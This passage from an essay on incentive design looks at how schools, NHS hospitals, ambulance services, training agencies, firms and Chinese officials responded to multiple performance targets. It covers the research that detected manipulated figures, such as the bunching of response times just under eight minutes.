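Suppose a pupil has a 3 in the weakest open slot and replaces it with a qualification worth 7, the value of an A in 2016. The pupil's score rises by 4/10, or 0.4. If half the pupils in a school do this, the school's score rises by 0.2. At the time, the government treated a school as underperforming if its score was below −0.5, so 0.2 was a considerable gain for a few days' teaching. But because pupils' scores are compared with those of similar pupils elsewhere, the benefit shrank as more schools did it, and schools that refused fell behind.

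The government removed the ECDL from the measure for the 2018 results, but schools still benefit from finding the qualifications that offer the most points for the least work. The measure also has only eight slots, so a ninth subject earns a school nothing unless it beats one of the others.

Progress 8 is suspended in 2026. Because of the pandemic, the government cancelled the primary-school tests that the 2025 and 2026 GCSE pupils were due to sit in 2020 and 2021, so there is no starting point from which to measure their progress. In November 2025, the government said that it would abolish a separate measure based on the academic subjects and consult on changing the slots in Progress 8. Part of the aim was to give the arts a better place. Such a change alters which subjects are rewarded, and schools can be expected to rearrange their timetables in response.

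### Where unlisted work held up

In these cases, the number of indicators does not explain whether work outside them suffered. Doctors had 146 indicators, and some of the care not covered by them fell behind. Indian teachers were rewarded for only two subjects, yet the other two improved.

Spare capacity seems to matter more. Teachers in Andhra Pradesh could do more of everything, and perhaps the better nursing homes could too. A British doctor with a ten-minute appointment and a computer that prompts for rewarded tests has to leave something out. Unmeasured work also seems less likely to suffer when measured work helps with it, as reading may help with science, than when both compete for the same nurse's time.

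The strength of the incentive may be just as important. Up to 25% of a doctor's income depended on the indicators, while the teachers' bonus was about 3%. As in the worked example with three tasks, a long list with large payments could do more harm than a short one with small payments. We can't separate the effects of payment size and spare time in these cases, because the scheme with small payments was also the one in which people had time to spare.

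The form of the indicators matters as well as their number. Pass marks left out the weakest pupils in Chicago however many subjects had one, and ratios allowed Scottish practices to leave out patients. Adding another indicator of the same form would have covered another subject or disease, but not the people already left out.

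## Altering the figures under several targets: English hospitals and US job training

Doctors who fell behind on unrewarded tests were probably short of time, but altering a record takes almost none. An ambulance controller can change a response time from 8 minutes 20 seconds to 7 minutes 59 without neglecting other work, so a second target that competes for the same working hours gives the controller no reason to stop. A new target weakens the incentive to manipulate the old metric if whoever sets the targets also lowers the reward on that metric, or if the manipulation worsens the new score, as false closures did to the help desk's audit score.

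A second metric can also help expose false figures in the first, even when no reward is attached to it. It must respond to real performance but not to the manipulation, and it must be harder to alter than the first. Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, suggest checking response times against the share of cardiac arrest patients whose circulation returns. If ambulances really arrive sooner, that share should rise.

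Such a check needs many patients. Bevan and Hamblin cite Scottish research in which 6% of cardiac arrest patients seen within 14 minutes survived to leave hospital. The researchers estimated that between 8% and 10% would have survived if crews had reached them in eight or five minutes. For a service with 500 such patients a year, a rise from 6% to 8% means ten more survivors, but chance typically changes the number by about eight from year to year. Across 31 services of that size, there would be 310 more survivors, against chance variation of about 45. The check could therefore reveal a national problem but would rarely identify the service responsible. More patients regain circulation than survive, so Bevan and Hamblin's measure would be somewhat more precise.

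### The star ratings

From 2001 to 2005, the English government published an annual rating of zero to three stars for each hospital trust, an organisation that runs one or more National Health Service (NHS) hospitals. It also rated ambulance services from 2002. Each rating summarised about 50 targets, according to *What's measured is what matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006). A few were "key targets", many of them about waiting times, and the rest formed a balanced scorecard.

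Trusts with three stars gained more freedom from central control, while managers of trusts with none risked their jobs. Twelve hospital trusts got no stars in the first year, and six of their chief executives lost their jobs. In 2004, the *Sun* newspaper ran a two-page spread attacking the heads of the nine hospitals with no stars.

Ambulance services received penalty points for missing key targets. Four points meant one star, and six or more meant no stars. The table shows the rules for 2004–05. Category A calls are for conditions that may be immediately life-threatening, and category B calls are for serious but less urgent ones.

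| Key target | No points | Two points | Six points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of category A calls within 8 minutes | Over 74% | 65–74% | Under 65% |
| 95% of category A calls within 14 minutes (urban) or 19 (rural) | Over 94% | 90–94% | Under 90% |
| 95% of category B calls within 14 minutes (urban) or 19 (rural) | Over 92% | 80–92% | Under 80% |

A service that fell from 66% to 64% on the eight-minute target received zero stars, whatever its other scores, while a fall from 73% to 71% brought no extra penalty. As with the pass marks in schools, the pressure was greatest close to a threshold.

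The number of services that met the eight-minute target rose from 3 of 32 in 2000–01 to 26 of 31 in 2004–05. Wales and Scotland adopted the same target without publishing star ratings, and both still reached fewer than 60% of these patients in time.

### How ambulance services altered their response times

Under the eight-minute rule, the clock started when the call-taker had established the details of the emergency and stopped when a responder arrived. But services differed in when they started the clock, and staff could change recorded times by hand. Each service also decided which calls belonged in category A, and the share of calls placed there ranged from under 10% to over 50% across services.

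Staff at many services alleged that control rooms put a call in category A only if an ambulance could get there in time, or changed the category afterwards. The Commission for Health Improvement, then the NHS inspectorate, found hard evidence of this at only one service. It found much more evidence of a cruder method, "correcting" response times of just over eight minutes to eight minutes or less, which staff had done in about a third of services.

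The other key targets did little to prevent this. The 14- or 19-minute limit restricted how long a service could leave some patients waiting, which mattered because some services had allegedly moved ambulances from the countryside to towns. But a response of 8 minutes 20 seconds met that limit whether or not staff altered the recorded time. Changing a call's category could improve two scores at once. If an ambulance took ten minutes, moving the call from category A to category B removed a failure under the eight-minute target and added a success under the category B target.

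The inspectors detected the altered times from their distribution. In unaltered records, the number of calls declined unevenly as response times lengthened, with no abrupt change at eight minutes. Suspicious records showed many calls just before eight minutes and few just after. The inspectors fitted a trend to the calls with response times between 7:01 and 8:00 minutes, used it to predict the number between 8:01 and 9:00 minutes, and compared this with the actual number. At most of the services where they judged the drop after eight minutes significant, the actual number lay outside the range that should contain 95% of results.

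This test is better at detecting manipulation than at measuring its extent. Suppose 1,000 calls really take between seven and eight minutes and 900 take between eight and nine, part of a steady fall of 100 calls per minute. If staff move 200 of the slower calls and spread them evenly over the earlier minute, the records show 1,200 and 700. Extending that trend from 1,200 gives 1,100 calls in the later minute, so the estimated shortfall is 400, twice the number staff moved.

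The shape of the distribution also helped distinguish manipulation from carelessness. One service had a spike at every whole minute because its staff had rounded many of the times they entered by hand. Someone who checked only for a spike at eight minutes might have mistaken this for gaming.

The inspectors estimated that corrections to response times improved a service's performance by at most 6%, while performance had improved by up to 20% since 1999. For a service that improved by 20%, most of the gain was therefore not due to altered times. But the estimate doesn't cover calls put in the wrong category, which leave no gap at eight minutes if staff choose the category before the ambulance sets off. If staff changed the category afterwards, an inspector might find a surplus of category B calls at just over eight minutes, because the category B target wouldn't cause one there.

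The practice continued after it was detected. In 2006, after whistle-blowers at one service had contacted the NHS counter-fraud office, an audit found that six of the 31 services had recorded response times inaccurately. Inspectors had already named Wiltshire's service as one of the worst offenders. Its control room staff changed the times of nearly 600 category A calls and nearly 90 category B calls between April 2005 and July 2006. The government had made category B response times a key target shortly before, but staff still altered category A times, and they altered some category B times too.

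### Emergency departments and waiting lists

Hospitals had a key target of dealing with emergency patients within four hours. Bevan and Hood describe several ways of meeting it without improving the service. Doctors reported in surveys that hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring performance. Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of treating them within four hours. To meet a separate 12-hour limit on waits for a bed, staff put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds.

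Keeping patients in ambulances could slow the response to other emergencies, which would worsen a different metric, but that metric counted against the ambulance service because the star ratings assessed each organisation separately. A second metric can't deter gaming by an organisation that isn't penalised for a bad score on it.

Patient surveys provided a record that hospitals didn't control. In 2004–05, the official figures showed 96% of emergency patients spending less than four hours in the department, but only 77% of surveyed patients reported a stay that short. Some of the gap may be due to faulty memories or to differences in who answered. The survey figure had risen from 69% two years earlier. If patients' errors stayed about the same, hospitals had improved but also overstated their performance.

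Audits of waiting lists for planned treatment also found both error and deceit. The Audit Commission, which checked public spending, made spot checks at 41 trusts in 2002. It found reporting errors in at least one indicator at 19, and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three. The National Audit Office had reported in 2001 that nine trusts had improperly adjusted their lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. At five of the nine, the adjustments became known only after pressure from outsiders.

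No authority regularly audited the figures, so neither study shows how common manipulation was across the country. Bevan and Hood call this lack of auditing the "audit hole" and suggest that ministers had little reason to fill it, because an audit might have discredited the improvements they were announcing. They propose better auditing and making some of the monitoring random.

They concluded that reported performance had improved dramatically but that nobody knew how much of the improvement was genuine. Economists tried to find out by comparing England with Scotland.

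### Waiting times in England and Scotland

The English government gave hospitals until March 2001 to ensure that no patient was waiting more than 18 months for planned treatment. It then lowered the limit in stages to six months by the end of 2005. Scotland had a weaker guarantee, with no comparable penalties for managers.

Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2007), in *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, compared the change in each country after 2000. They estimated that the English policy reduced the share of listed patients waiting more than six months by 6 to 9 percentage points, depending on the records used. The proportional effect was largest for the longest waits, at around 20% for waits of over six months and close to 60% for waits of over a year.

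Choosing the right records was a large part of the work, because Scotland's published waiting-list figures left out patients who had declined an appointment, were temporarily unavailable, or needed treatment that doctors considered a low priority. In December 2002, the published figures included fewer than 79,000 of the nearly 109,000 people waiting. They showed almost nobody waiting more than a year, but Scotland would have missed its 12-month guarantee under English counting rules.

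English hospitals could also exclude time from their waiting figures by "suspending" patients who were unfit for surgery or unavailable. Hospital discharge records included this time, because they measured the whole period from the decision to admit a patient to the admission itself. The policy's estimated effect was similar in these records and in the published waiting lists, so suspensions alone did not account for the shorter waits. However, the decline in England's waits was less clear in the discharge records.

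The discharge records are incomplete too, because they omit patients the hospital removed from the waiting list without treating them. Some removals were proper, for example because the patient had died or been treated elsewhere, but the totals don't show which ones.

Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008), in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, looked instead at whether suspensions and removals from the waiting list rose when a hospital was in danger of missing its target. They measured this danger as the share of patients on the list who would exceed the limit unless the hospital treated them within the next three months. For each extra percentage point, suspensions rose by about 1.9% and removals by about 2.7%. The share was about ten points higher at a hospital under heavy pressure than at one under light pressure, which implies roughly 20% more suspensions and 30% more removals.

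A patient's fitness for surgery shouldn't depend on how close the hospital is to missing a target, so this is fairly strong evidence that hospitals used suspensions to meet the target. It is less clear that they misused removals, because a hospital under pressure also has good reason to check its list and take off people who no longer need treatment.

The other results were favourable. The policy cut the average wait by 13 days and raised planned admissions by 11%, and emergency admissions did not fall. Hospitals did not appear to treat patients out of order to meet the target. Waits did not bunch just below the limit, perhaps because the limit kept falling and a patient who waited just under 15 months one year could break the 12-month limit the next.

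The death rate within 30 days of admission fell by 0.33 percentage points more in England than in Scotland, from an average of about 1.7%. For heart attack patients it fell by 2.1 points more, from an average of 15.8%. Other changes in English hospitals could have contributed, and hospitals under greater pressure from the target had neither more nor fewer deaths. More importantly, these figures cover only admitted patients. Propper and colleagues acknowledge that they could not detect harm to people whose treatment was delayed by a suspension or prevented by a removal.

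### The four-hour target and deaths

Bevan and Hood's account conflicts more directly with the study by Kelman and Friedman, who found none of the predicted harms from the four-hour target. They studied 2003 to 2006, so their results don't rule out some earlier manipulation. Their national analysis could also have missed behaviour confined to a few hospitals.

In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (2018), Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye studied individual visits from the early 2010s, when the target was still in force. They found that an unusually large number ended just before four hours, and used the rest of the distribution of visit lengths to estimate how long these patients would have stayed without the target. They concluded that the target had shortened the affected patients' stays by about 20 minutes and cut their deaths within 30 days by about 14%.

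A cluster of visits just under four hours could mean that doctors worked faster or that clerks changed the times. Data on deaths help distinguish these explanations, because emergency departments don't control death records and changing a recorded time wouldn't save anyone. If Gruber and colleagues are right, many of those patients really got faster care.

Doctors also changed their medical decisions to meet the target. They did more tests and admitted more patients to wards, which raised costs. Either the extra admissions or the shorter waits could therefore have saved lives. Gruber and colleagues compared patients with different conditions, and hospitals that were more or less crowded, and judged that the shorter waits were the more likely cause. This evidence is suggestive, because the target changed waits and admissions at the same time.

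The studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Bevan and Hood document manipulation at particular hospitals and ambulance services, while the economists estimate average effects on patients. Both can be right, as in New Zealand's emergency departments, where real improvement and gaming occurred together. The evidence from Propper, Gruber and their colleagues makes it hard to argue that hospitals met their targets mainly by manipulation, but it doesn't show that the published figures are accurate or that no patients were harmed.

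A parliamentary committee heard that a major hospital had met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Incident reports showed that 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result. The hospital's figures for new patients may have been accurate, but they did not show this harm.

The NHS budget grew quickly during the star-rating years, which probably also helped England improve. Propper and colleagues found that the extra spending did not explain their results, but they thought it had probably made it easier to reorganise services. Nuffield Trust's *Improving access to treatment* (2024) reports that by June 2024 the English NHS was missing nine of its eleven main waiting-time targets. It calls for fewer targets, based on how much care the NHS can provide.

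### The Job Training Partnership Act

An American training programme let managers control when the government measured their results. Under the Job Training Partnership Act of 1982, about 600 local agencies trained poor and unemployed people, and states rewarded agencies that met several performance standards. The original standards for adults covered the share of trainees who had a job when they left the programme, the same share among welfare recipients, the average starting wage, and the cost per job placement.

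An agency measured a trainee's employment on the day it recorded the trainee's exit, and it could record the exit up to 90 days after training ended. It could therefore record the exit immediately if the trainee had a job, and wait if not. Waiting could only help the agency's measured employment rate, because some unemployed trainees would find work in the meantime.

The end of the programme year on 30 June gave agencies another opportunity to alter their figures. The table shows three agencies that each need a 60% employment rate for an award and have recorded 100 exits. Each also has 20 unemployed trainees whose exits it could record this year or next.

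| Employed among the first 100 | Rate if the agency waits | Rate if it records all 20 now | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40% | 33% | Record them now, since the award is already lost |
| 62 | 62% | 52% | Wait, to keep the award |
| 75 | 75% | 62.5% | Record them now, since the award is safe |

The first and third agencies start the next year without 20 likely failures. If a state paid extra for exceeding the standard, the third would also have a reason to wait.

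The other three standards did not counteract this, so an agency judged on all four could gain as much by manipulating exit dates as one judged on the employment rate alone. The average wage covered only trainees who had jobs, so delaying the exit of unemployed trainees left it unchanged. The cost per placement did not rise, because the number of placements stayed the same. Delaying the exit of unemployed welfare recipients raised the employment rate for that group too.

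Pascal Courty and Gerald Marschke (2004), in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, detected the practice by comparing the date each trainee finished training with the date the agency recorded the trainee's exit. Agencies tended to record the exits of employed trainees promptly and to delay recording those of unemployed ones. The comparison revealed this manipulation because the date training ended was not rewarded, so agencies had no reason to falsify it. They might have had a reason if the government had started penalising long delays.

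Courty and Marschke estimated that the manipulation made training less effective at raising earnings, which suggests that it took up staff time or distorted decisions about training, rather than only delaying paperwork. Manipulation may take effort from other tasks, at least when managers have to track dozens of trainees and plan around a deadline. The government later began measuring employment about three months after the exit date, so agencies could no longer see the result before choosing that date.

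### A general test for distortion

Detecting the exit-date trick required knowing what to look for. In *A General Test for Distortions in Performance Measures* (2008), Courty and Marschke proposed a test that doesn't require knowing how agents game a metric. It compares how closely the metric tracks the goal before and after the principal starts rewarding the metric. If agents respond by gaming, the metric should track the goal less closely.

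For example, suppose that before agencies are rewarded for their employment rate, trainees' annual earnings gains are $200 higher at agencies whose rate is ten points above average. If the difference shrinks to $100 once the rate earns awards, a high rate has become a much weaker sign of good training. Courty and Marschke applied the test to the training programme and found evidence of distortion.

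The test needs a measure of the goal itself and a period when somebody recorded the metric without rewarding it. Other changes made at the same time could also weaken the relationship between the metric and the goal. The test also misses uniform gaming. If every agency inflated its employment rate by five points, the better agencies would lead by the same amount and the relationship would look as strong as before.

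### Short-term results and long-term gains

Even with honest figures, the government might not have been able to tell which agencies were helping people. The employment rate counts everyone who has a job, including those who would have found one without training. If 70% of one agency's trainees find work but 65% would have done so anyway, the agency has raised their employment rate by five percentage points. Another agency where 50% find work, but only 35% would have otherwise, has raised it by 15 points but gets a lower score.

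*The Performance of Performance Standards*, by James Heckman, Carolyn Heinrich and Jeffrey Smith (2002), could measure the added value because the government had sponsored an experiment. At 16 of the local agencies, researchers had randomly offered some applicants a place in the programme and turned others away for a time. Comparing the two groups showed how much training had changed employment and earnings over the following years.

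Heckman and colleagues found that the short-term metrics were only weakly, and sometimes negatively, related to these long-term gains. Adding another employment or wage figure from the same few months would probably have repeated the error, because it too would have counted people who needed no help. They also found that selecting applicants who were likely to score well had little effect on the programme's efficiency, because those applicants benefited from training about as much as others did.

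Comparing trainees with applicants who had been turned away gave a measure that agencies could not improve by changing an exit date. But the experiment was expensive, required refusing training to eligible people, and took years to produce results. The states had to decide on awards every year, and they had only the short-term figures for nearly all of the 600 agencies.

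## Which targets win when there are many

People who face several targets rarely divide their effort according to the official weights. They respond to each target's effective weight, meaning how much more they can expect to earn from an extra hour spent on it. For a target with a pass mark, this is:

effective weight = pay for meeting the target × rise in the chance of meeting it per hour of work

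Two targets that pay the same can therefore have very different effective weights, because performance on one is easier to improve or because the agent is already sure of meeting the other. If a superior decides afterwards how much each target counted, the agent also has to guess how much each will pay.

### Splitting a fixed bonus

Suppose a company pays a shop manager a bonus of up to £600 a year, divided equally among the targets, and the manager won't work an extra hour for less than £8. The table shows what an extra hour earns on three possible targets.

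| Target | Rise in the chance of meeting it | Only target (£600) | One of three (£200 each) | One of six (£100 each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate stock records | 12 points | £72 | £24 | £12 |
| Sales growth | 5 points | £30 | £10 | £5 |
| Customer loyalty | 2 points | £12 | £4 | £2 |

The manager would work on any of these if it were the only target. With three targets, customer loyalty gets no extra work. With six, sales growth gets none either, and if the three new targets are as hard to improve as loyalty, the manager does extra work only on the stock records. To make loyalty worth an hour's work in a scheme with six targets, the company would have to pay £400 for each target, or £2,400 in all. The example with three tasks showed that stronger total incentives can draw effort away from unrewarded work.

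Splitting the bonus also reduces the reward for manipulating each figure, but manipulation and honest work may stop at different numbers of targets. A manager who could falsify any of these figures in a few minutes, but would not risk it for less than £150, would still falsify them with three targets but not with six. By then, the manager would also have stopped honest work on loyalty and sales.

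### Seventeen measures at a plumbing distributor

Griffith and Neely (2008) studied a company that spread a bonus over many metrics while spending about the same in total on bonuses (*Incentives and Managerial Experience in Multi-Task Teams*). The company distributed heating and plumbing products through small branches with about ten staff each. Until August 2002, branch staff in its two largest UK divisions shared a bonus based on their branch's profits, which the branch manager divided at his discretion. Senior managers worried that branches were competing with each other for customers, timing investments to protect their bonuses and neglecting customer loyalty. They based the bonus in one division on a balanced scorecard of 17 measures instead and kept the old scheme in the other.

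Each month, the company graded each branch green, amber or red on each measure. An ordinary employee earned £3 for each green, £1.50 for each amber and nothing for a red. Employees could earn at most £51 a month this way, about 5% of a typical salary. Moving one measure from red to green earned each employee £3 a month and usually required help from colleagues.

Griffith and Neely matched each of 156 branches in the scorecard division with the nearest branch in the other division, which sold to many of the same builders. They measured how the difference between each pair changed, adjusting for the weather and national demand. Monthly sales rose by about £8,300 per branch in the first year and £8,900 in the second, compared with an average of £152,500. Costs rose too, so trading profit rose by only £771 and £995, and neither increase was statistically significant.

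Transport accounted for much of the extra cost. The scorecard included a transport target, but it made up only a quarter of one measure, or about 1.5% of the available points. Transport costs rose by £704 a month in the first year and £1,014 in the second. These increases equaled 8% to 11% of the extra sales, whereas transport normally cost these branches less than 3% of sales. Branches may have won orders that were expensive to deliver. Higher costs also lowered their scores on the profit measures, but only three of the 17 measures depended directly on profit, which had previously determined the whole bonus.

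Before the scorecard, trading profits in that division had been falling relative to the other division's, and this relative decline stopped once the scorecard began. If the decline would otherwise have continued, the average result understates the scorecard's benefit.

### Why experienced managers did better

The economist Michael Jensen objected that a balanced scorecard doesn't tell people how to trade one objective against another. When every measure pays the same, staff may choose the easiest. One branch manager told Griffith and Neely that he did this. He said of the coloured grades, "I knew which ones I could influence easily", and he worked on those and left the rest.

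Other managers found ways to influence measures that their colleagues considered uncontrollable. The monthly report showed how many customers a branch had lost, but not which ones or why. An experienced manager asked his long-serving counter staff, who noticed when a regular had not come in for a week or so, and he could then act.

The payroll data fit this explanation. The scorecard raised monthly trading profit by about £1,850 in the first year and £2,200 in the second where managers had more than ten years' experience, but by only about £200 and £70 where they had less. These estimates are imprecise, so chance could account for part of the gap. Experienced managers might also have differed in other ways, though age did not explain the result. The published version, *Performance Pay and Managerial Experience in Multitask Teams* (2009), also concludes that experienced managers responded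 better.

Branches that earned more of the available points on non-financial measures also did better financially, including those with poor financial results beforehand. This is limited evidence that the company chose the right measures, because better management at a branch during those years would probably have improved both.

Experience had the opposite effect in two field experiments at a retail chain. *Performance Pay and Prior Learning* reports that paying managers for sales had almost no effect on average and helped only in stores where job experience was low. A bonus on sales alone may help newcomers more because it gives them a reason to learn what raises sales, which experienced managers already know. With 17 measures, managers also have to work out which ones are worth pursuing, and experience may help with that.

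### Precision and distance from a pass mark

Even when two targets are equally hard to improve, measurement error can change how much effort each attracts. Suppose an office earns a bonus if its recorded score reaches 80, and the recorded score equals its true score plus a normally distributed random error. The table shows how much a one-point improvement raises the office's chance of earning the bonus.

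| True score | Precise metric (standard deviation 1) | Imprecise metric (standard deviation 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from 75 to 76 | 0 points | 5 points |
| Rises from 79 to 80 | 34 points | 8 points |
| Rises from 85 to 86 | 0 points | 4 points |

An office close to the pass mark has a much stronger incentive to work on the precise metric than on the imprecise one. Further away, it has almost no incentive to work on the precise metric, but it still has a reason to work on the imprecise one, because with luck an improvement could be enough to pass. A precise target can therefore draw most of an office's effort or none of it, depending on where its pass mark is.

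Burgess, Propper and colleagues (2017), in *Incentives in the Public Sector*, studied a scheme in which precision varied considerably. Jobcentre Plus, the British agency that found work for unemployed people and paid their benefits, ran a team bonus in 17 of its 90 districts from April 2002 to March 2003. There were five targets, each worth the same:

| Target | How the agency measured it |
|---|---|
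| Job placements | Monthly count for each office, with more points for priority clients |
| Service to job seekers | Quarterly checks of each district, with assessors posing as customers |
| Service to employers | Quarterly survey of employers in each district |
| Other work | Quarterly check of a sample of cases in each district |
| Benefit errors and fraud | Sampled cases, with all 17 districts counted as one |

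Staff received nothing unless their district met at least two targets. Meeting all five earned them between 7.5% and 8.5% of average pay. The agency reported progress on errors and fraud only well after the scheme had ended, so Burgess and colleagues left that target out of their analysis.

A comparison of offices in the bonus districts with similar offices elsewhere found no average effect on job placements per worker. In the smallest offices, with fewer than 12 front-line staff, placements rose by about 21%. The three quality measures did not change significantly.

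Burgess and colleagues suggest that staff put their extra effort into placements because the agency measured these more precisely. A manager could also see each month which office was short of placements, but could not tell which office had caused a poor quality score. They attribute the effect of office size to free-riding. The bonus depended on a whole district of 264 to 1,535 people, so one person's work made little difference to it, but colleagues in a small office could see who was slacking.

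How far districts were from the pass mark may also have mattered. All 17 met the target for service to job seekers, but only six met the one for service to employers. If districts expected to meet the job-seeker target anyway, it gave them almost no incentive to improve, however precisely the agency measured it. It would also have weakened the rule that a district had to meet two targets to qualify for a bonus. A district sure of this one could qualify by meeting the placement target and neglecting the other three, although each further target it met would have increased its bonus.

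The agency hoped that rewarding quality would stop staff from sacrificing it for placements, and quality did hold up. But no district had a bonus for placements alone, so the study can't show whether quality would have fallen without its own targets.

The evidence on small offices has limits. Burgess and colleagues had no figures from before the scheme for comparison, because the agency had just redrawn its district boundaries. They also left out offices that were already merging with benefit offices, because the reorganisation had disrupted work there. When they also excluded offices due to merge later that year, the effect in small offices was no longer statistically significant, though this second exclusion removed about half of the offices with bonuses. The agency paid the bonus in large offices too, but Burgess and colleagues calculate that a placement bonus aimed only at small offices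 would have cost about £74 for each extra person placed in work, if the original estimate is right.

### When supervisors choose the weights

A company can avoid fixed weights by letting supervisors judge the scorecard as a whole. Gibbons and Kaplan favour having executives use judgement in this way over putting the measures into a pay formula. Kaplan, who helped invent the scorecard, had also advised companies to try out their measures for several months, or even a year, before attaching pay to them.

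Christopher Ittner, David Larcker and Marshall Meyer (2003) spent several years studying a retail bank that gave its supervisors this discretion. According to Martin's summary, supervisors gave more weight to financial measures than to non-financial ones, and more to measures with explicit targets than to those without. They did not favour the non-financial measures that best predicted later financial results, although predicting those results is a large part of the reason for adding non-financial measures.

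Supervisors could also ignore measures that were on the scorecard, consider things that weren't, and change their criteria from one period to the next. Suppose an employee spends the spring improving customer satisfaction, then finds that the bonus depended on revenue. Next time, the employee has good reason to work on revenue, whatever the scorecard contains. If the criteria change again, the employee may conclude that the best way to earn a bonus is to please the supervisor. Employees complained of favouritism, and the bank eventually abandoned the scorecard.

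The weights mattered so much partly because the measures on a scorecard usually don't rise and fall together. Meyer, in *Rethinking Performance Measurement*, points out that profitability, market share, customer satisfaction and efficiency are only weakly correlated across companies, and sometimes negatively. If they were strongly correlated, one measure would be enough and the weights would matter little. Because they aren't, a supervisor can make either of two employees look better by changing the weights.

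Meyer concludes that neither a formula nor judgement works well for combining measures to set pay, because people game a formula and can't see how their results affect their pay when the company relies on judgement. The bank's experience supports the second point, but it was one company, and another might have trained its supervisors better or required them to explain their weights. Staff at the plumbing distributor, by contrast, knew exactly what each measure paid, but they couldn't tell from the equal payments which measures the business most needed them to improve.

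### Competing targets in Chinese local government

Chinese officials compete for promotion, and for decades their superiors judged them largely on economic growth. Pollution targets conflict with growth because the quickest way to cut emissions may be to slow factories. Du and Yi, in *Environmental Target and Government Performance in China*, note that earlier studies disagreed about whether such targets work. They point to the different goals of central and local government, and to the centre's difficulty in knowing what local officials do.

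In late 2005, China's central government made cuts in sulphur dioxide, an air pollutant, the main criterion for judging city mayors and Party secretaries. Chen, Li and Lu (2018), in *Career concerns and multitasking local bureaucrats*, found that this caused a significant fall in emissions. Officials may have acted on the target, even though doing so could slow growth, because the government had made it the main criterion instead of just adding it to a list.

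Under a minimum standard for air quality, city leaders gain nothing more from cleaner air once they are certain to meet the standard for the year, but they still benefit from economic growth. Cao, Weng and colleagues tested this with daily air quality data in *Hybrid Contracts, Multitasking, and Incentives* (2023) and found that air quality worsened significantly after a city had secured its target early.

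Cao and colleagues found that air quality tended to improve once a city was certain to miss the standard, although the same reasoning suggests that its leaders should give up at that point too. Officials may have expected their superiors to treat a narrow miss more leniently than a wide one, in which case the standard was not strictly pass-or-fail. The improvement was weaker in cities under greater pressure to grow, so the growth target still mattered.

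### Cleaner air or better figures

The recorded decline in air quality after a city met its standard has two possible explanations. Officials might have let factories run harder once the city had met the target, or they might have been tampering with the readings and stopped when they no longer needed to. Satellite measurements, which local officials can't alter, would help distinguish between the two.

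Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang (2017) found clearer signs of altered reports in a Chinese safety programme. From 2004, the central government gave each province ceilings for several categories of accidental death, and exceeding a ceiling could hurt officials' chances of promotion. In each category, far fewer provinces reported totals just above the ceiling than just below it. Safety measures can reduce deaths, but they can't easily hold the total just below a limit. Like the gap just after eight minutes in the ambulance records, this pattern suggests that officials adjusted the figures.

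The separate ceilings did not stop officials from manipulating any one category. They may even have made it easier, if officials could report a death under a category that still had room. But a drop at the ceiling can't show whether officials moved deaths between categories or left them out.

Some of the improvement may still have been real. Provinces that also gave city officials incentives for safety reported larger falls in accidental deaths. The incentives might have led those officials to enforce safety rules more strictly, or to hide deaths before the reports reached the province. A count from a source with no stake in the ceilings, such as hospital records, would be better evidence of how many lives the programme saved.

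### Testing the number of metrics

None of these studies changed only the number of targets. The plumbing distributor came closest, because it spent about as much on the scorecard as it had on the profit bonus. But it also replaced managers' discretion with a formula and gave them detailed monthly reports. Griffith and Neely suspect that the information in these reports helped experienced managers more than the incentives did. If so, the company might have got much of the benefit by circulating the reports and keeping the profit bonus.

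Comparisons between companies are harder still to interpret. In *Performance Implications of Strategic Performance Measurement in Financial Services Firms*, Ittner, Larcker and Randall found that firms using a broader set of measures had higher stock returns than firms with similar strategies. Better measurement may have improved their decisions, but successful firms may also have more money to spend on measurement. The result concerns how widely firms used the measures, not whether they split a fixed bonus among them.

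Meyer would prefer about three financial and three non-financial measures, though he admits these numbers are arbitrary. He reports that companies commonly have 50 or 60 top-level measures, and one of the longest lists he saw had 90. If a company spread the distributor's maximum bonus of £612 a year equally over 90 measures, each would be worth about £6.80.

A planned trial with Chinese civil servants would vary the number of indicators more directly. *Designing Performance Indicators for Career Incentives*, from J-PAL, a research centre that runs randomised trials of social policies, proposes four ways of judging officials. Their superiors would have complete discretion, would choose only the weights on a set of indicators, or would follow a published formula with either a few clear indicators or a larger, less precise set. Comparing the two formulas would show whether the longer list worked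 better in practice, but not whether any difference came from the number of indicators or from their precision.

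## Hiding, randomising and replacing metrics

The plumbing branch manager knew exactly what each grade paid and worked only on those he could easily influence. If the company hadn't told him which measures would count, he would have taken a risk by neglecting any of them. Jeremy Bentham made this argument about civil service examinations in 1830. Ederer and colleagues quote him on the benefits of "impossibilizing the knowledge" of which part of a subject the examiners will test, so that candidates have to be competent in every part.

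Bevan and Hood proposed something similar for English hospitals. In the *British Medical Journal* in 2004, they called for "more randomness in the assessment of performance, at the expense of transparency". They compared it to an unseen exam, for which the safest preparation is to cover the whole syllabus.

Ederer and colleagues also describe how American law schools responded to the published formula that the magazine *U.S. News* used to rank them. The formula was a weighted sum of reputation (40%), selectivity (25%), graduates' employment (20%) and faculty resources (15%). Some schools enrolled fewer full-time students to raise the median admission score, and some created make-work jobs for their graduates. In 2010 the magazine signalled that it would stop being "totally transparent about key methodology details".

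Hiding the weights alone might not have stopped the make-work jobs. If such jobs are cheap, a school gains by creating them even if employment has only a small weight. Uncertainty about weights mainly affects how people divide their effort between demanding tasks, which is the problem Ederer and colleagues analyse.

### A coin toss between two weightings

In the earlier example, one of the agent's two tasks needs 1.5 times as much effort per unit as the other, and only the agent knows which. Here the work is worth the larger effort plus three times the smaller effort.

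Offering a choice of published linear contracts fails because agents take the one that pays extra for the task they find easy. Making one contract more generous doesn't help, because if it attracts agents who find task 2 hard, it is even more attractive to those who find task 2 easy. This happens even if the difference in difficulty is tiny.

The principal can instead publish two weightings, commit to choosing between them at random, and reveal the choice only after the work is done. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two tasks earns 2.5 per unit and which earns nothing. An agent who does one unit of the easier task gets either 2.5 or 0, which averages 1.25. With the same total effort, the agent could do 0.4 units of each task and get 1 for certain. Someone who dislikes risk will accept somewhat lower average pay if it varies less.

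Ederer and colleagues derive the gap that remains between the two efforts:

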